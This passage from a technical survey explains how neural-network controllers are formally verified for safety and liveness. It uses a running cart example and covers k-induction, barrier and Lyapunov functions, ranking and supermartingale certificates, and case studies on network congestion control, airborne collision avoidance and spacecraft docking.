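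A larger k can allow a proof to succeed even when the safe set is not inductive. For example, suppose the cart with momentum starts with |p| ≤ 4 and a speed of at most 3, and the controller brakes fully at every step. With k = 1 the proof fails, because a cart at 9.9 with speed 5 is safe but becomes unsafe at the next step. The proof still fails with k = 6, because a cart slowing down from speed 6 can pass through the safe positions −10, −4, 1, 5, 8 and 10 and then reach 11.

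The inductive step succeeds with k = 7. The cart would have had to be at −17 one step before reaching −10, which is unsafe, and no other sequence of seven safe states leads to an unsafe one. From the permitted starts, the cart travels at most 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so bounded model checking finds no violation. This completes the proof without a formula for the stopping distance.

The 2021 tool whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two queries, increasing k until it finds a violation, completes a proof or runs out of time. Amir and colleagues applied it to Pensieve, the video-streaming controller. The property was that if downloads are slow and little video is in reserve, Pensieve lowers the resolution before the video ends. Their previous tool, which used only bounded model checking, had found no violation but could not prove that none existed. Using k-induction with k = 1, they proved the property in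 about 20 minutes, under assumptions they describe as realistic. The corresponding property, that Pensieve raises the resolution when conditions are good, had already turned out to be false.

Such proofs can assume very little about the plant. Nobody has an exact model of the internet, so whiRL 2.0 allows the network to respond to each decision in many ways. The main restriction is that successive controller inputs, which each contain a history of recent measurements, must agree on the measurements they share. A proof then covers every network behavior that fits the assumptions, but the solver may return counterexamples that no real network would produce. The Aurora results described earlier also came from k-induction.

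### Barrier functions

For plants that move continuously, there is no next state to check. A barrier function h instead assigns each state a number that is at least 0 inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. If the plant follows ẋ = f(x, u), where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, Li and colleagues give the condition as

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some constant α > 0. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. So h may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches 0. It follows that h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative if h(0) is not negative. The set where h ≥ 0 is thus the continuous-time counterpart of an inductive invariant, and the guarantee has no time limit.

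Suppose the cart moves continuously, with ẋ = u and the same controller as before, and let h(x) = 100 − x². Then h changes at the rate −2xu. Since u always has the opposite sign to x, this rate is never negative, so the condition holds wherever |x| ≤ 10.

In larger systems the set where h ≥ 0 may have a curved boundary, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as inputs. Li and colleagues therefore place a box around the set and verify that every state in the box satisfies either h(x) < 0 or the inequality. Branch and bound can prove this even when the controller, the plant model and h are all neural networks. However, Marzari and colleagues observe that learning a certificate such as h shifts the burden of verification without removing it, because someone must then verify the certificate.

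A control barrier function requires only that, at each state, some permitted action satisfies the inequality. This condition concerns the plant and its actuators, and does not establish that a trained controller chooses such an action. A system can enforce the inequality by correcting actions that violate it while the controller runs.

The continuous-time condition also assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but most digital controllers choose an action and hold it until the next update. Holding the action can make a system unsafe even when the controller satisfies the continuous-time condition. For example, the controller u = −2.2x from the first section satisfies the barrier condition for the continuous cart, with the same h. If it updates only once per second, a cart that starts at 10 moves to −12 by the next update.

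In ARCH-COMP, three tools verified a single-pendulum controller that updated every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, and under that assumption the same controller violated its specification.

### When a condition on single steps makes the loop safe

A sensible step-wise property may not keep a closed loop safe, as u = −2.2x showed. Momentum is another reason it can fail. If the property requires full braking to the left whenever p ≥ 9, a controller could satisfy it for every input and still let the cart reach 9 at speed 5, when it is too late to brake. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can also be robust at each step and still become unsafe as errors accumulate.

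The gap closes if the step-wise property comes from an invariant. Its precondition is then that the state is in I, and its postcondition is that the action leads to another state in I. For the original cart and |x| ≤ 10, this means

−10 ≤ x + u ≤ 10.

At 0 the controller could choose any action from −10 to 10, but at 10 it must not move the cart further right. The faulty controller violates the condition near 10, where it outputs +1. A controller that meets the condition for every x in I keeps the cart safe forever, because this is the step condition in the definition of an inductive invariant.

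Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), apply this idea to continuous plants. Their method starts with a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of actions in each state. In their cruise-control example, the following car may always brake fully, and it may choose a gentler action if the distance and speed meet certain conditions. They prove in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine software with physical motion, that every controller within the envelope avoids a collision for unlimited time. The proof supplies an invariant. A tool then turns the envelope into a formula for the permitted actions, and the network has to satisfy

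state in the invariant ⇒ action permitted by the envelope.

This is a condition on single evaluations of the network, so a network verifier can check it without simulating the car. Teuber and colleagues prove that if it holds, the safety theorem for the envelope also holds for the closed loop with the network. The theorem depends on the plant model, which in the cruise-control example assumes that the car in front drives at constant speed and that the controller acts at least once every T seconds. Someone also has to find an envelope and prove it safe, though for well-studied systems the control literature may already contain one.

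The resulting conditions are often nonlinear, for example because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The tool N3V replaces each nonlinear condition with linear approximations, then checks any apparent counterexample against the original condition. For cruise control, it took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove safety or list all the counterexamples. In a separate test, a controller that steered an airship in wind did very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space. It failed only under unlikely gusts, and the problem was found only through verification.

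### Airborne collision avoidance

VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, uses neural networks to tell a pilot whether to climb or descend. Researchers have analysed it over both short horizons and unlimited time, using different versions of the networks.

In the ARCH-COMP benchmark, a descending aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, and the vertical distance between them must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The pilot can follow an advisory with any of several accelerations, so the tools tested two fixed rules for choosing one. If the pilot always chooses the middle value, the system is safe for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, and unsafe for 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the value that brings the aircraft closest together, only the slowest of these descents is safe.

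CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same results on all eight cases, and JuliaReach matched them on the four it tested. Each case took less than half a second. The violations are conclusive, but the proofs establish less than the written specification requires, because the specification covers every sequence of choices, including those in which the pilot switches between accelerations.

Teuber and colleagues examined networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons over an unlimited time horizon. They allowed altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet and vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, but only intruders in level flight. A separate network handles each previous advisory. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, after about 21 and 17 minutes of computation. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one case, the network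 switched from an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more to one for an equally steep descent, and a near-collision followed six seconds later.

The two proofs do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, which earlier work had also left out. Even the two networks that had passed produced counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending. Checking such a large range took hours for most of the networks, but a ten-second check from a four-foot band of starting altitudes could not have supported a claim that the whole system was safe or that it was unsafe.

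### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, changing only the last action before the violation may be too late, as it is for the cart at 9.9 with speed 5. Retraining can fix one fault but introduce others. Kresse and colleagues describe a more targeted method, ReachECO, for controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign one action to each.

ReachECO propagates reachable sets forward until one of them leads to an unsafe state. It then looks for another action there that has a safe continuation. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a continuation that is one step longer. It can also add regions that cannot be made safe to the losing set. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for a choice that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original controller. Verification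 then resumes from the earliest affected step. The procedure always ends, either with a verified controller or with the answer "unknown".

The authors tested ReachECO on five cruise-control systems, with starting states that covered about 96% of the region from which a collision can be avoided. It repaired all five, and in each case the reachable sets stopped growing, which proved safety for unlimited time. When the method started with only the definition of a collision, repair and verification took 19 seconds on average. With the exact losing set, they took 2 seconds and changed 8.2% of the controller's behavior, compared with 96.9% for a method that retrained the same type of controller on its failures. Another retraining method, which did not use the losing set, produced no controller that avoided every collision, even in simulation.

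The repaired controllers also earned more reward, averaging 3,861 compared with 2,434 before the repair, so repairing them for safety did not reduce performance in this example.

The original controller for a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle showed no unsafe behavior in 1,000 test runs, but verification failed after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. Some of these cells lay in regions that the test runs almost never visited. The original controller may have had rare faults there, or the computed sets may have been too large, in which case the repair changed actions that were already safe.

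ReachECO also produced three verified controllers for a version of the ARCH-COMP docking task. The competition's own controller was not among them; it is an ordinary neural network with no finite set of cells to repair. The tests so far involve systems with only a few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues regard larger systems as the most important remaining challenge.

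## Liveness: proving that a goal is eventually reached

A safety proof does not show that the cart gets anywhere. A liveness proof also needs a measure of progress towards the goal.

### Ranking functions

A ranking function V gives each state a number that is at least 0 and must fall by at least a fixed amount ε > 0 at every step that starts outside the goal. Since V cannot fall below 0, every run from a state x reaches the goal in at most V(x)/ε steps. Like an inductive invariant, a ranking function reduces a question about whole runs to one about single steps. A verifier only has to search for a state outside the goal from which V falls by less than ε.

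For the cart, let V = |x|. Where |x| is at least 2, the cart moves 1 closer to zero, so V falls by 1. Where |x| is between 0.1 and 2, the cart halves its distance to zero, so V falls by |x|/2, which is more than 0.05. V therefore falls by at least 0.05 at every step outside the goal. From |x| = 10, V has to fall by 9.9 to reach the edge of the goal, which takes at most 9.9/0.05 = 198 steps. The cart actually takes 13. The bound is loose because it uses the smallest fall for every step, and falls that small happen only right beside the goal.

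With the faulty controller from the first section, V rises from 9.995 to 10.995, so a verifier would return 9.995 as a counterexample. The cart does fail to reach its goal in that case, but a counterexample to V does not always mean that the controller fails. A robot that has to back away from its goal to get around an obstacle may arrive every time, even though its distance to the goal sometimes rises. Proving that it arrives would require a different V.

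The decrease at each step must also be at least some fixed amount. Suppose another controller halves the cart's distance to 1 at every step. Starting at 2, the cart moves to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. Its |x| falls at every step, but by less and less, and the cart never gets below 1.

On an unlimited track, V = |x| is still a ranking function for the original controller, because V falls by 1 wherever |x| is at least 2. Every run reaches the goal, but a cart that starts farther away takes longer, so no fixed number of steps is enough for all runs. A ranking function can therefore prove that the goal is eventually reached even where "within k steps" is false for every k.

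### Lyapunov functions

Control engineers use a Lyapunov function V, a close relative of the ranking function, to prove that a system settles at an equilibrium. Li and colleagues give the conditions for a plant that moves in steps. V must be 0 at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and V(g(x)) < V(x) must hold at every state x other than the equilibrium, where g is the closed-loop map.

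These conditions do not require V to fall by a minimum amount, and they could not, because V becomes arbitrarily small near the equilibrium. But if V and g are continuous and the region is closed and bounded, the fall has a positive minimum outside any small zone around the equilibrium. V is then a ranking function for reaching that zone, as long as runs stay in the region.

In their example code, Li and colleagues require V to fall by at least 10% at each step, apart from a small tolerance. The cart meets this requirement with V = |x|, whose smallest proportional fall is exactly 10%, from 10 to 9. After n steps V is at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is below 0.1 from n = 44 onwards. The same function therefore gives a deadline of 44 steps instead of 198, because this requirement better describes how it falls.

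The tolerance deals with the equilibrium itself, where V cannot fall because it is already 0. Close by, the fall is too small for computed bounds to confirm. The condition in the code is

V(g(x)) < 0.9V(x) + 0.000001.

Applying this repeatedly shows that V eventually drops below any level above 0.00001. The verifier therefore proves that the system reaches a very small zone around the equilibrium, but not that V converges to 0.

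Runs must also stay where the verifier has checked the condition. Suppose it has checked a square with corners at (±2, ±2), and V = x² + y². A step from (2, 2) to (2.5, 0) lowers V from 8 to 6.25 but leaves the square. The disc V ≤ 4 fits inside the square, and a run that starts in the disc cannot leave it, because leaving would raise V. The disc is therefore part of the region of attraction, the set of starts from which the system is sure to settle. Li and colleagues note that requiring V to fall throughout a box often fails even when a valid certificate exists, so they apply the condition only where V is within the chosen limit, as they do with barrier functions.

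### The Aurora congestion controller

Nobody has to find a ranking function if a solver can rule out long delays directly. Amir and colleagues did this in 2021 for Aurora, the internet controller described earlier. Its 30 inputs are three measurements for each of its last ten decisions:

- the latency gradient, which is how fast the delay is changing;
- the latency ratio, which is the current delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far;
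- the sending ratio, which is the rate at which data leaves the sender divided by the rate at which it arrives.

A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative output lowers it.

Let G(x) mean that Aurora makes the desired decision in state x, and let T(x, x′) mean that state x′ can follow x. The solver looks for k states in a row without a desired decision:

∃x₁, …, xₖ: T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

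The sequence may start anywhere, as in the inductive step of k-induction. If no such sequence exists, any k consecutive states include a desired decision, which is a deadline and so formally a safety property. If the solver finds a sequence, the result is inconclusive, because the desired decision might come one step later. The method cannot succeed for a system like the cart on the unlimited track, which has no common deadline.

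The proof succeeded with k = 2 for rate increases in excellent conditions and with k = 5 for decreases in poor ones. Both results assume that conditions persist, because all ten sets of measurements in each of the k states must lie in the stated range. Consecutive states share nine of the ten sets, so the first result applies only when 11 sets in a row show excellent conditions, and the second only when 14 in a row show poor ones.

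"Excellent" means that the latency gradient is within a small tolerance of 0, the latency ratio is within the same tolerance of 1, and the sending ratio is exactly 1. "Poor" means that delays are just as low and steady but the sending ratio is at least 2, so the sender transmits data at least twice as fast as it arrives. This can happen in networks with little buffer space, which drop excess data instead of queueing it. The proof therefore does not cover the more familiar kind of congestion, in which queues build up and delays grow.

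The proof also applies only to the network that Amir and colleagues checked. They trained several more copies of Aurora on the same data until each earned about the same reward, then looked for poor conditions in which a copy failed to lower its sending rate at the next step. Some copies failed only when the highest recent sending ratio was at least twice the lowest, while for others failure depended on the absolute size of the ratios. Copies with similar rewards behaved differently outside the training data, so each would need its own proof.

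### Training a network to be the ranking function

For larger systems, a person may be unable to guess a suitable V. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to serve as V and then uses a solver to check it. The trained network is the certificate, and the systems verified are digital circuits with no learned controller.

The method handles any property written in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". It builds a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property. A violating run has to pass through accepting modes infinitely often, so the method requires that V never rise and that it fall at every step taken from an accepting mode. Since V cannot fall forever, no run of the system can violate the property. For "eventually reach the goal", the automaton stays in one accepting mode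 until the system reaches the goal, so V must fall at every step until then, as an ordinary ranking function does.

Training starts from random runs of the circuit. For a step from s to s′ that leaves an accepting mode, the training loss is

ReLU(V(s′) − V(s) + ε),

which is 0 if V falls by at least ε and positive otherwise. For other steps the formula omits ε. Most machine learning aims for a small average loss, but here the loss has to be exactly 0, because any step with a positive loss may already violate the conditions. A solver then checks every possible step of the circuit. If it finds a counterexample, training resumes with that step included.

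On 194 hardware tasks, for any time limit under five hours, the method completed on average 34% more tasks than nuXmv, an established academic tool, and 11% more than the leading commercial one.

This version requires the conditions on V to hold in every state, including states that no run reaches. Suppose the cart's controller does nothing when |x| is above 10.5. The cart stays still there, so no V can fall, even though no run from a permitted start reaches those states. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by learning a threshold κ along with V. Every starting state must have V ≤ κ, and the conditions on V apply only to steps from states with V ≤ κ. Since V never rises on those steps, these states form an inductive invariant. For this cart, V = 20|x| and κ = 200 would work, with V falling by at least 1 at every step outside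 the goal.

The newer method also replaces gradient-based training with a solver that computes the network's weights. It starts with no data and a linear V, and the checker supplies counterexamples one round at a time. If no linear function fits them, the method adds a neuron and tries again. Linear functions alone were enough for 48% of the tasks, and the full method completed 87%.

| Type of property | Tasks | 2025 method | nuXmv | 2024 method |
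|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 206 | 190 | 206 | not applicable |
| Liveness only | 219 | 192 | 180 | 172 |
| Safety and liveness | 209 | 172 | 154 | not applicable |

Giacobbe and colleagues describe the circuits as textbook-level and caution that the results may not carry over to other workloads. Applying the method to a learned controller would require the solver to reason about the controller's network as well as V. If the plant has real-valued states, the proof would also need an explicit condition that each fall in V is at least some fixed amount. Any strict fall in V meets this condition in a circuit because a circuit has finitely many states.

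### Controllers with memory

Some controllers, such as recurrent neural networks, remember earlier observations by passing a set of internal values from each step to the next. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, treat those values as part of the state. They prove that no algorithm can decide every temporal-logic property of such systems when the property has no time limit. Properties with a time limit are decidable, provided that linear pieces can describe the networks and the plant exactly.

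They can confirm "eventually reach the goal" only by showing that every run reaches it within some number of steps. As with Aurora, a positive answer therefore proves a deadline. They can refute the property by finding a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without having met the goal. The faulty cart's run is a lasso because it goes from 9.995 to 10.995 and back. For a controller with memory, both the plant's state and the remembered values have to repeat.

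A run can also miss its goal without ever repeating a state, as when the cart starts at 2 and keeps halving its distance to 1. An invariant can prove that this cart never reaches the goal, because the set of positions from 1 to 2 contains the start and does not overlap the goal, and no step leaves it.

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether three recurrent controllers eventually swing a pendulum upright, using four definitions of "upright" and a search depth of at most 20 steps. Fast bound computations settled none of the 12 cases, so all required an exact solver. Three cases, all for the controller with two recurrent layers, exceeded the 10,000-second limit. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in the pendulum's physics with linear pieces, so any proof applies to that approximation.

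*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses "eventually" for a requirement with a deadline. Every run must reach the goal set within a specified number of steps.

### Reaching the goal with a stated probability

Random disturbances can make it impossible to guarantee that every run reaches the goal. Suppose a gust of wind moves the cart by +0.05 or −0.05 at each step, with equal probability. If every gust pushed the cart away from zero, each new distance would be |x|/2 + 0.05 once |x| was below 2. The cart would get ever closer to 0.1 without reaching it, although the probability of such a run is 0.

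On average the gusts cancel out, and |x| still falls by at least 0.05 per step outside the goal. A function that never rises on average is called a supermartingale. If such a function V is also non-negative and falls on average by at least a fixed ε > 0 per step outside the goal, the system reaches the goal with probability 1. The average number of steps is at most V(x)/ε, which is 200 for the cart starting at |x| = 10.

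Larger disturbances might push a system into an unsafe state before it reaches the goal. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses a certificate that bounds the probability of this. V must be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 in every starting state, and at least λ in every unsafe state, for some λ > 1. In states outside the goal where V ≤ λ, V must fall by at least ε on average.

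Because V does not increase on average, the probability that it ever rises from 1 to λ is at most 1/λ. If V stays below λ, its average decrease ensures that the system reaches the goal with probability 1. The probability that the system reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state is therefore at least 1 − 1/λ.

Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound for systems that move only a limited distance per step. V then needs at least N steps to rise to λ, and on average it shrinks by a factor γ < 1 at each step. The probability of failure is therefore at most γᴺ/λ. In their example, where λ = 100 and γ = 0.99, this lowers the bound from 1% to less than 0.15%.

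In a test of the approach, a simulated agent had to cross a grid of nine rooms while random noise disturbed its movement. A single controller trained for the whole journey sometimes steered the agent into a wall and could not be verified. Dividing the journey into shorter trips, each with its own controller and certificate, produced a route made up of three verified trips.

Dividing a journey makes verification easier but can weaken the guarantee, because the probabilities multiply. The verified probability was at least 75.1% for the trip from the starting room to its neighbor and at least 71.4% for the trip from there to the next room. Multiplying them gives a guarantee of only 53.6% for both trips, while a single controller for both had a verified probability of 57.7%. These are lower limits, and the true probabilities may be much higher. In the simulated runs shown in the paper, the three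 controllers on the final route never hit a wall.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a similar certificate for plants that move continuously under random noise. It trains the controller and the certificate together, and its guarantee has the same form, 1 − 1/β, where β is a chosen constant.

Reinforcement learning may already produce something close to such a certificate. Many training algorithms estimate a value function, which is the average future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, this function can be converted into a supermartingale for any property in linear temporal logic. The proof assumes that the controller satisfies the property with probability 1 and that the expected time to make progress has an upper limit.

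For the cart without wind, let the reward be 1 for every step in the goal and 0 elsewhere, and let each later step count 0.9 times as much as the one before. From n steps away, the value is 0.9ⁿ/(1 − 0.9), or 10 × 0.9ⁿ. Let W be 10 minus this value. W is a ranking function because each step lowers it by 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which is about 0.28 when the cart is 13 steps away and 1 on the last step before the goal.

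The theorem assumes a controller that already satisfies the property, so training alone does not establish the property, and someone still has to check that W falls as required. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid world, where they could compute the value functions by solving equations. In larger systems a neural network would have to approximate the value function, and its errors could easily exceed the required fall in W.

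### Verifying a simpler copy of the controller

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, verify decision trees instead of the neural networks themselves. They train a tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, to imitate each network. Their main system has five simulated drones that exchange messages and cooperate to capture three fixed targets on a 20-by-20 grid. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time.

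The trees satisfied 16 of 18 requirements when checked with PRISM, a tool that computes the probabilities of temporal-logic properties. They met all five safety requirements and five of the six liveness requirements. The liveness requirement they failed was to capture all three targets in at least 50% of episodes; they did so in 43.8%. Every episode ends within 200 steps, so "eventually" in this study means within 200 steps. This limit alone guarantees one of the liveness requirements, that the episode eventually ends.

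The deadline also made it possible to test the neural networks by simulation, since otherwise no finite simulation could show that a drone would never reach its target. Farooq and Iqbal ran 10,000 episodes and compared six of the properties:

| Property | Trees | Neural networks | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Leaving the permitted area | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
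| Minimum separation kept | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

The safety results carried over from the trees to the networks within 0.6 percentage points, while the liveness and cooperation results differed by up to 4.4. Farooq and Iqbal attribute this to the trees and networks disagreeing mostly where coordination matters and rarely where safety is at stake. They found 68% of the disagreements in crowded areas, where a drone has at least three others within communication range, and only 7% in states where a drone is close to colliding with another.

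The explanation is plausible, but the data do not establish it. The 7% is hard to interpret without knowing how often drones are that close together. If they are that close 7% of the time, the trees are no more accurate in those states than elsewhere. Capturing at least one target is also a liveness property, and it carried over as well as minimum separation did.

Another possible reason is that the results with small differences were all close to 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for a large difference in percentage points. Of the six results, the collision rate had the largest relative difference, with the trees' rate one and a half times the networks'. Capturing all targets also depends on many more decisions than capturing one, so small disagreements have more chances to affect the outcome.

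The networks did better than the trees on all six properties. The PRISM model sometimes replaces a tree's choice with a random action, to represent uncertainty about the imitation. This may explain only a small part of the 4.4-point difference in liveness, since removing the randomness changed the liveness results by less than 0.3 points.

Farooq and Iqbal's evidence about the networks comes from simulations, not a proof. They derive a worst-case limit on the probability of a collision by adding the 2.1% disagreement rate once for each of the 200 steps, but the result is 4.2, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. The simulations used random starting positions, and Farooq and Iqbal point out that drones that start in a cluster or near the boundary could behave differently.

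## Requiring safety and liveness together

Most control tasks need a specification that requires both safety and liveness. Safety alone allows a cart that never moves and so never reaches its goal, and liveness alone allows one that swings out to 11, which is unsafe, before it returns and reaches its goal.

### The reach-while-avoid task

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, define the combined task with three sets of states: starting states, goal states and unsafe states. No unsafe state may be a start or a goal. Every run x₀, x₁, x₂, … from a starting state must then meet two conditions:

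- Reach: some xₜ is a goal state.
- Avoid: no xₜ is an unsafe state.

By Alpern and Schneider's definitions, the combination is not a safety property, because a run that stays safe but never reaches the goal violates it, and no finite beginning of that run shows the violation. It is also not a liveness property, because once a run has been unsafe, no continuation can satisfy it.

The earlier requirement "safe until goal" is slightly weaker. A run that reaches the goal and crashes afterwards satisfies it but fails reach-while-avoid.

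### One function for both parts

Mandal and colleagues certify both parts with a single function V on states. For some constants α > β and ε > 0, it has to meet three conditions, where g is again the closed-loop map:

- V(x) ≤ β for every starting state x.
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x.
- V(x) − V(g(x)) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

V must also have a lower bound, ψ. Every run from a starting state begins with V at most β. Whenever V is at most β and the system is not yet in the goal, the third condition makes V fall by at least ε, so after t steps without reaching the goal, V is at most β − tε. Unsafe states have V ≥ α > β, so the run cannot enter one on the way. Since V cannot fall below ψ, the run must reach the goal within (β − ψ)/ε steps.

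For the cart, V = |x| works with β = 10, α = 11 and ε = 0.05. Permitted starts have |x| ≤ 10, unsafe states have |x| ≥ 11, and |x| falls by at least 0.05 at every step outside the goal, as shown earlier. Since |x| is never below 0, the cart reaches the goal within 10/0.05 = 200 steps. States with |x| between 10 and 11 form a buffer. They are not unsafe, but no run from a permitted start enters them. The faulty controller fails the third condition at 9.995, where it sends the cart into the buffer.

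The lower bound on V is essential. Suppose the track has no right-hand end, the cart starts somewhere with x ≥ 1, only states with x ≤ −11 are unsafe, and the controller always moves the cart 1 to the right. With V = −x, β = 10, α = 11 and ε = 1, all three conditions hold, but the cart never reaches the goal at 0.

The function V acts as both a barrier function and a ranking function. Unlike an ordinary ranking function, it always gives a single deadline for all initial states, because V ≤ β at each of them. The certificate therefore proves a stronger property than "eventually", although the deadline may be too long to be useful.

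### The spacecraft docking task

Mandal and colleagues tested the method on a simulated spacecraft, the deputy, that has to dock with another, the chief. The chief stays at the origin of a plane, and the deputy's state consists of its position (x, y) and its velocity (ẋ, ẏ). The controller chooses two thrust forces, Fₓ and F_y, each clipped to between −1 and 1 newton. The motion follows a standard linear approximation for two nearby craft in orbit:

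ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + Fₓ/m

ÿ = −2nẋ + F_y/m

Here m = 12 kg is the deputy's mass and n = 0.001027 radians per second is the orbital rate. Within 10 metres of the chief and at permitted speeds, the terms in n add up to less than 1% of the acceleration from full thrust. The deputy therefore moves at nearly constant velocity when its thrusters are off, and has to fire them again to slow down.

The safety requirement is a speed limit that tightens as the deputy approaches:

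√(ẋ² + ẏ²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²).

The speed limit is about 0.51 metres per second at 150 metres from the chief, 0.22 at 10 metres and 0.2 at the chief. A deputy that starts from rest 10 metres away and accelerates at full thrust exceeds the limit in under three seconds. The unsafe set also includes positions more than a metre outside the square of permitted starts.

The goal is a square with sides of 0.7 metres, which fits inside the benchmark's original docking circle and is easier to describe with linear inequalities. The speed limit needs a linear form too. A companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024), estimates each vector's length by projecting the vector onto many fixed directions and taking the largest result. It uses 400 directions, which keeps the error to at most 0.003%, and rounds so that the approximate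 unsafe region contains the true one.

The team also changed the controller to make it easier to verify. They cut its two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20, replaced smooth activation functions with ReLUs, and initially trained it from starting points within 5 metres of the chief instead of 150. They also removed the current speed and the speed limit from its inputs, because these are nonlinear functions of the state. The controller must now learn to compute both from its position and velocity.

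### Networks that dock and networks that stay safe

Before choosing a network size, Mandal and colleagues trained networks of several sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated 4,000 runs with each. The deputy started at rest, with x and y both between −10 and 10 metres, and had at most 2,000 steps to dock.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Safe runs | Runs that docked | Average steps to dock |
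|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

The smallest network never broke the speed limit but seldom docked, while the next smallest always docked but broke the limit in 89% of runs. The reward encourages this kind of result because it adds up separate terms for getting closer, saving fuel, docking and obeying the limit, so a network can make up for a loss on one term with a gain on another. Moving slowly, for example, helps a network obey the limit but hurts its progress.

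But the task does allow both safety and docking, since the network with two layers of 64 achieved both in all its runs. Size alone does not explain the results, because the share of safe runs falls from 100% to 11%, rises to 30%, falls to 5% and returns to 100% as the networks grow. Training another network of the same size might have given a different result. Mandal and colleagues conclude that even small networks can be trained to dock fairly easily, but that training does not reliably make even large ones safe.

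As with the faulty cart controller, even a perfect score in simulation would not be a proof.

### Training until no counterexample remains

Docking takes at least 50 steps on average, so a solver would have to handle 50 or more copies of the network to check whole runs directly. Mandal and colleagues also tried dividing the state space into cells and drawing an arrow from one cell to another if some state in the first could lead to one in the second. If the arrows formed no cycles outside the goal and none led out of the region, every run would have to dock. In practice, cycles appeared even when the controller worked. The same happens with the cart if one cell covers positions from 0.1 to 1. A step from 0.9 to 0.45 stays in that cell and creates a cycle, although no run remains there for more than a few steps. A certificate avoids this problem because V measures progress within a cell.

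They therefore trained a second network, with two hidden layers of 30 neurons, to serve as V. Like Giacobbe and colleagues, they alternated training with verification until no counterexample remained. Whenever the verifier, Marabou, found a state that violated the conditions, they added nearby states to the training data. Unlike Giacobbe and colleagues, they trained a controller along with V, starting from one that reinforcement learning had produced. The final proof therefore applies to the new controller and does not cover the original one. They set β to 1, α to 1.00001 and ε to 10⁻⁷. Training required V to fall by 0.0001 at every sampled state, a thousand times as much as Marabou then had to prove for all states. This margin allowed V to fall slightly less between samples.

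Training can also produce a network that satisfies the third condition by giving almost every state a value above β, since V has to fall only where it is at most β. The condition on starting states prevents this only if the training data include enough starting states.

### Filtered and composed certificates

Mandal and colleagues ran this basic procedure five times for each of five start regions, from [−1, 1] to [−5, 5], with a limit of 12 hours per attempt. Only one of the 25 attempts produced a verified certificate, which was for the smallest region and took three hours.

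A filtered certificate reduces what the neural network has to learn. A simple test identifies goal states, where V is set to −10, and unsafe states, where V is set to 1.2. The network supplies V only for the remaining states. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically. Progress also becomes easier to learn, because without the filter an untrained network might give some goal states high values, and V would then rise when a docking succeeded.

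For states with V ≤ β that are outside the goal and unsafe sets, the verifier now checks that the next state is not unsafe, and that it either is in the goal or has a V at least ε lower. Filtering produced certificates in all five attempts for [−1, 1] and [−2, 2], and in two of five for [−3, 3]. No attempt succeeded for the two larger regions.

Mandal and colleagues composed several certificates, each with its own controller. The first certificate covers a small region around the chief. The second controller starts from a larger region and only has to bring the deputy to a state that the first certificate covers. More stages can be added in the same way. A simple rule selects the controller for the starting region and switches to the next one inward whenever the deputy reaches its intermediate goal.

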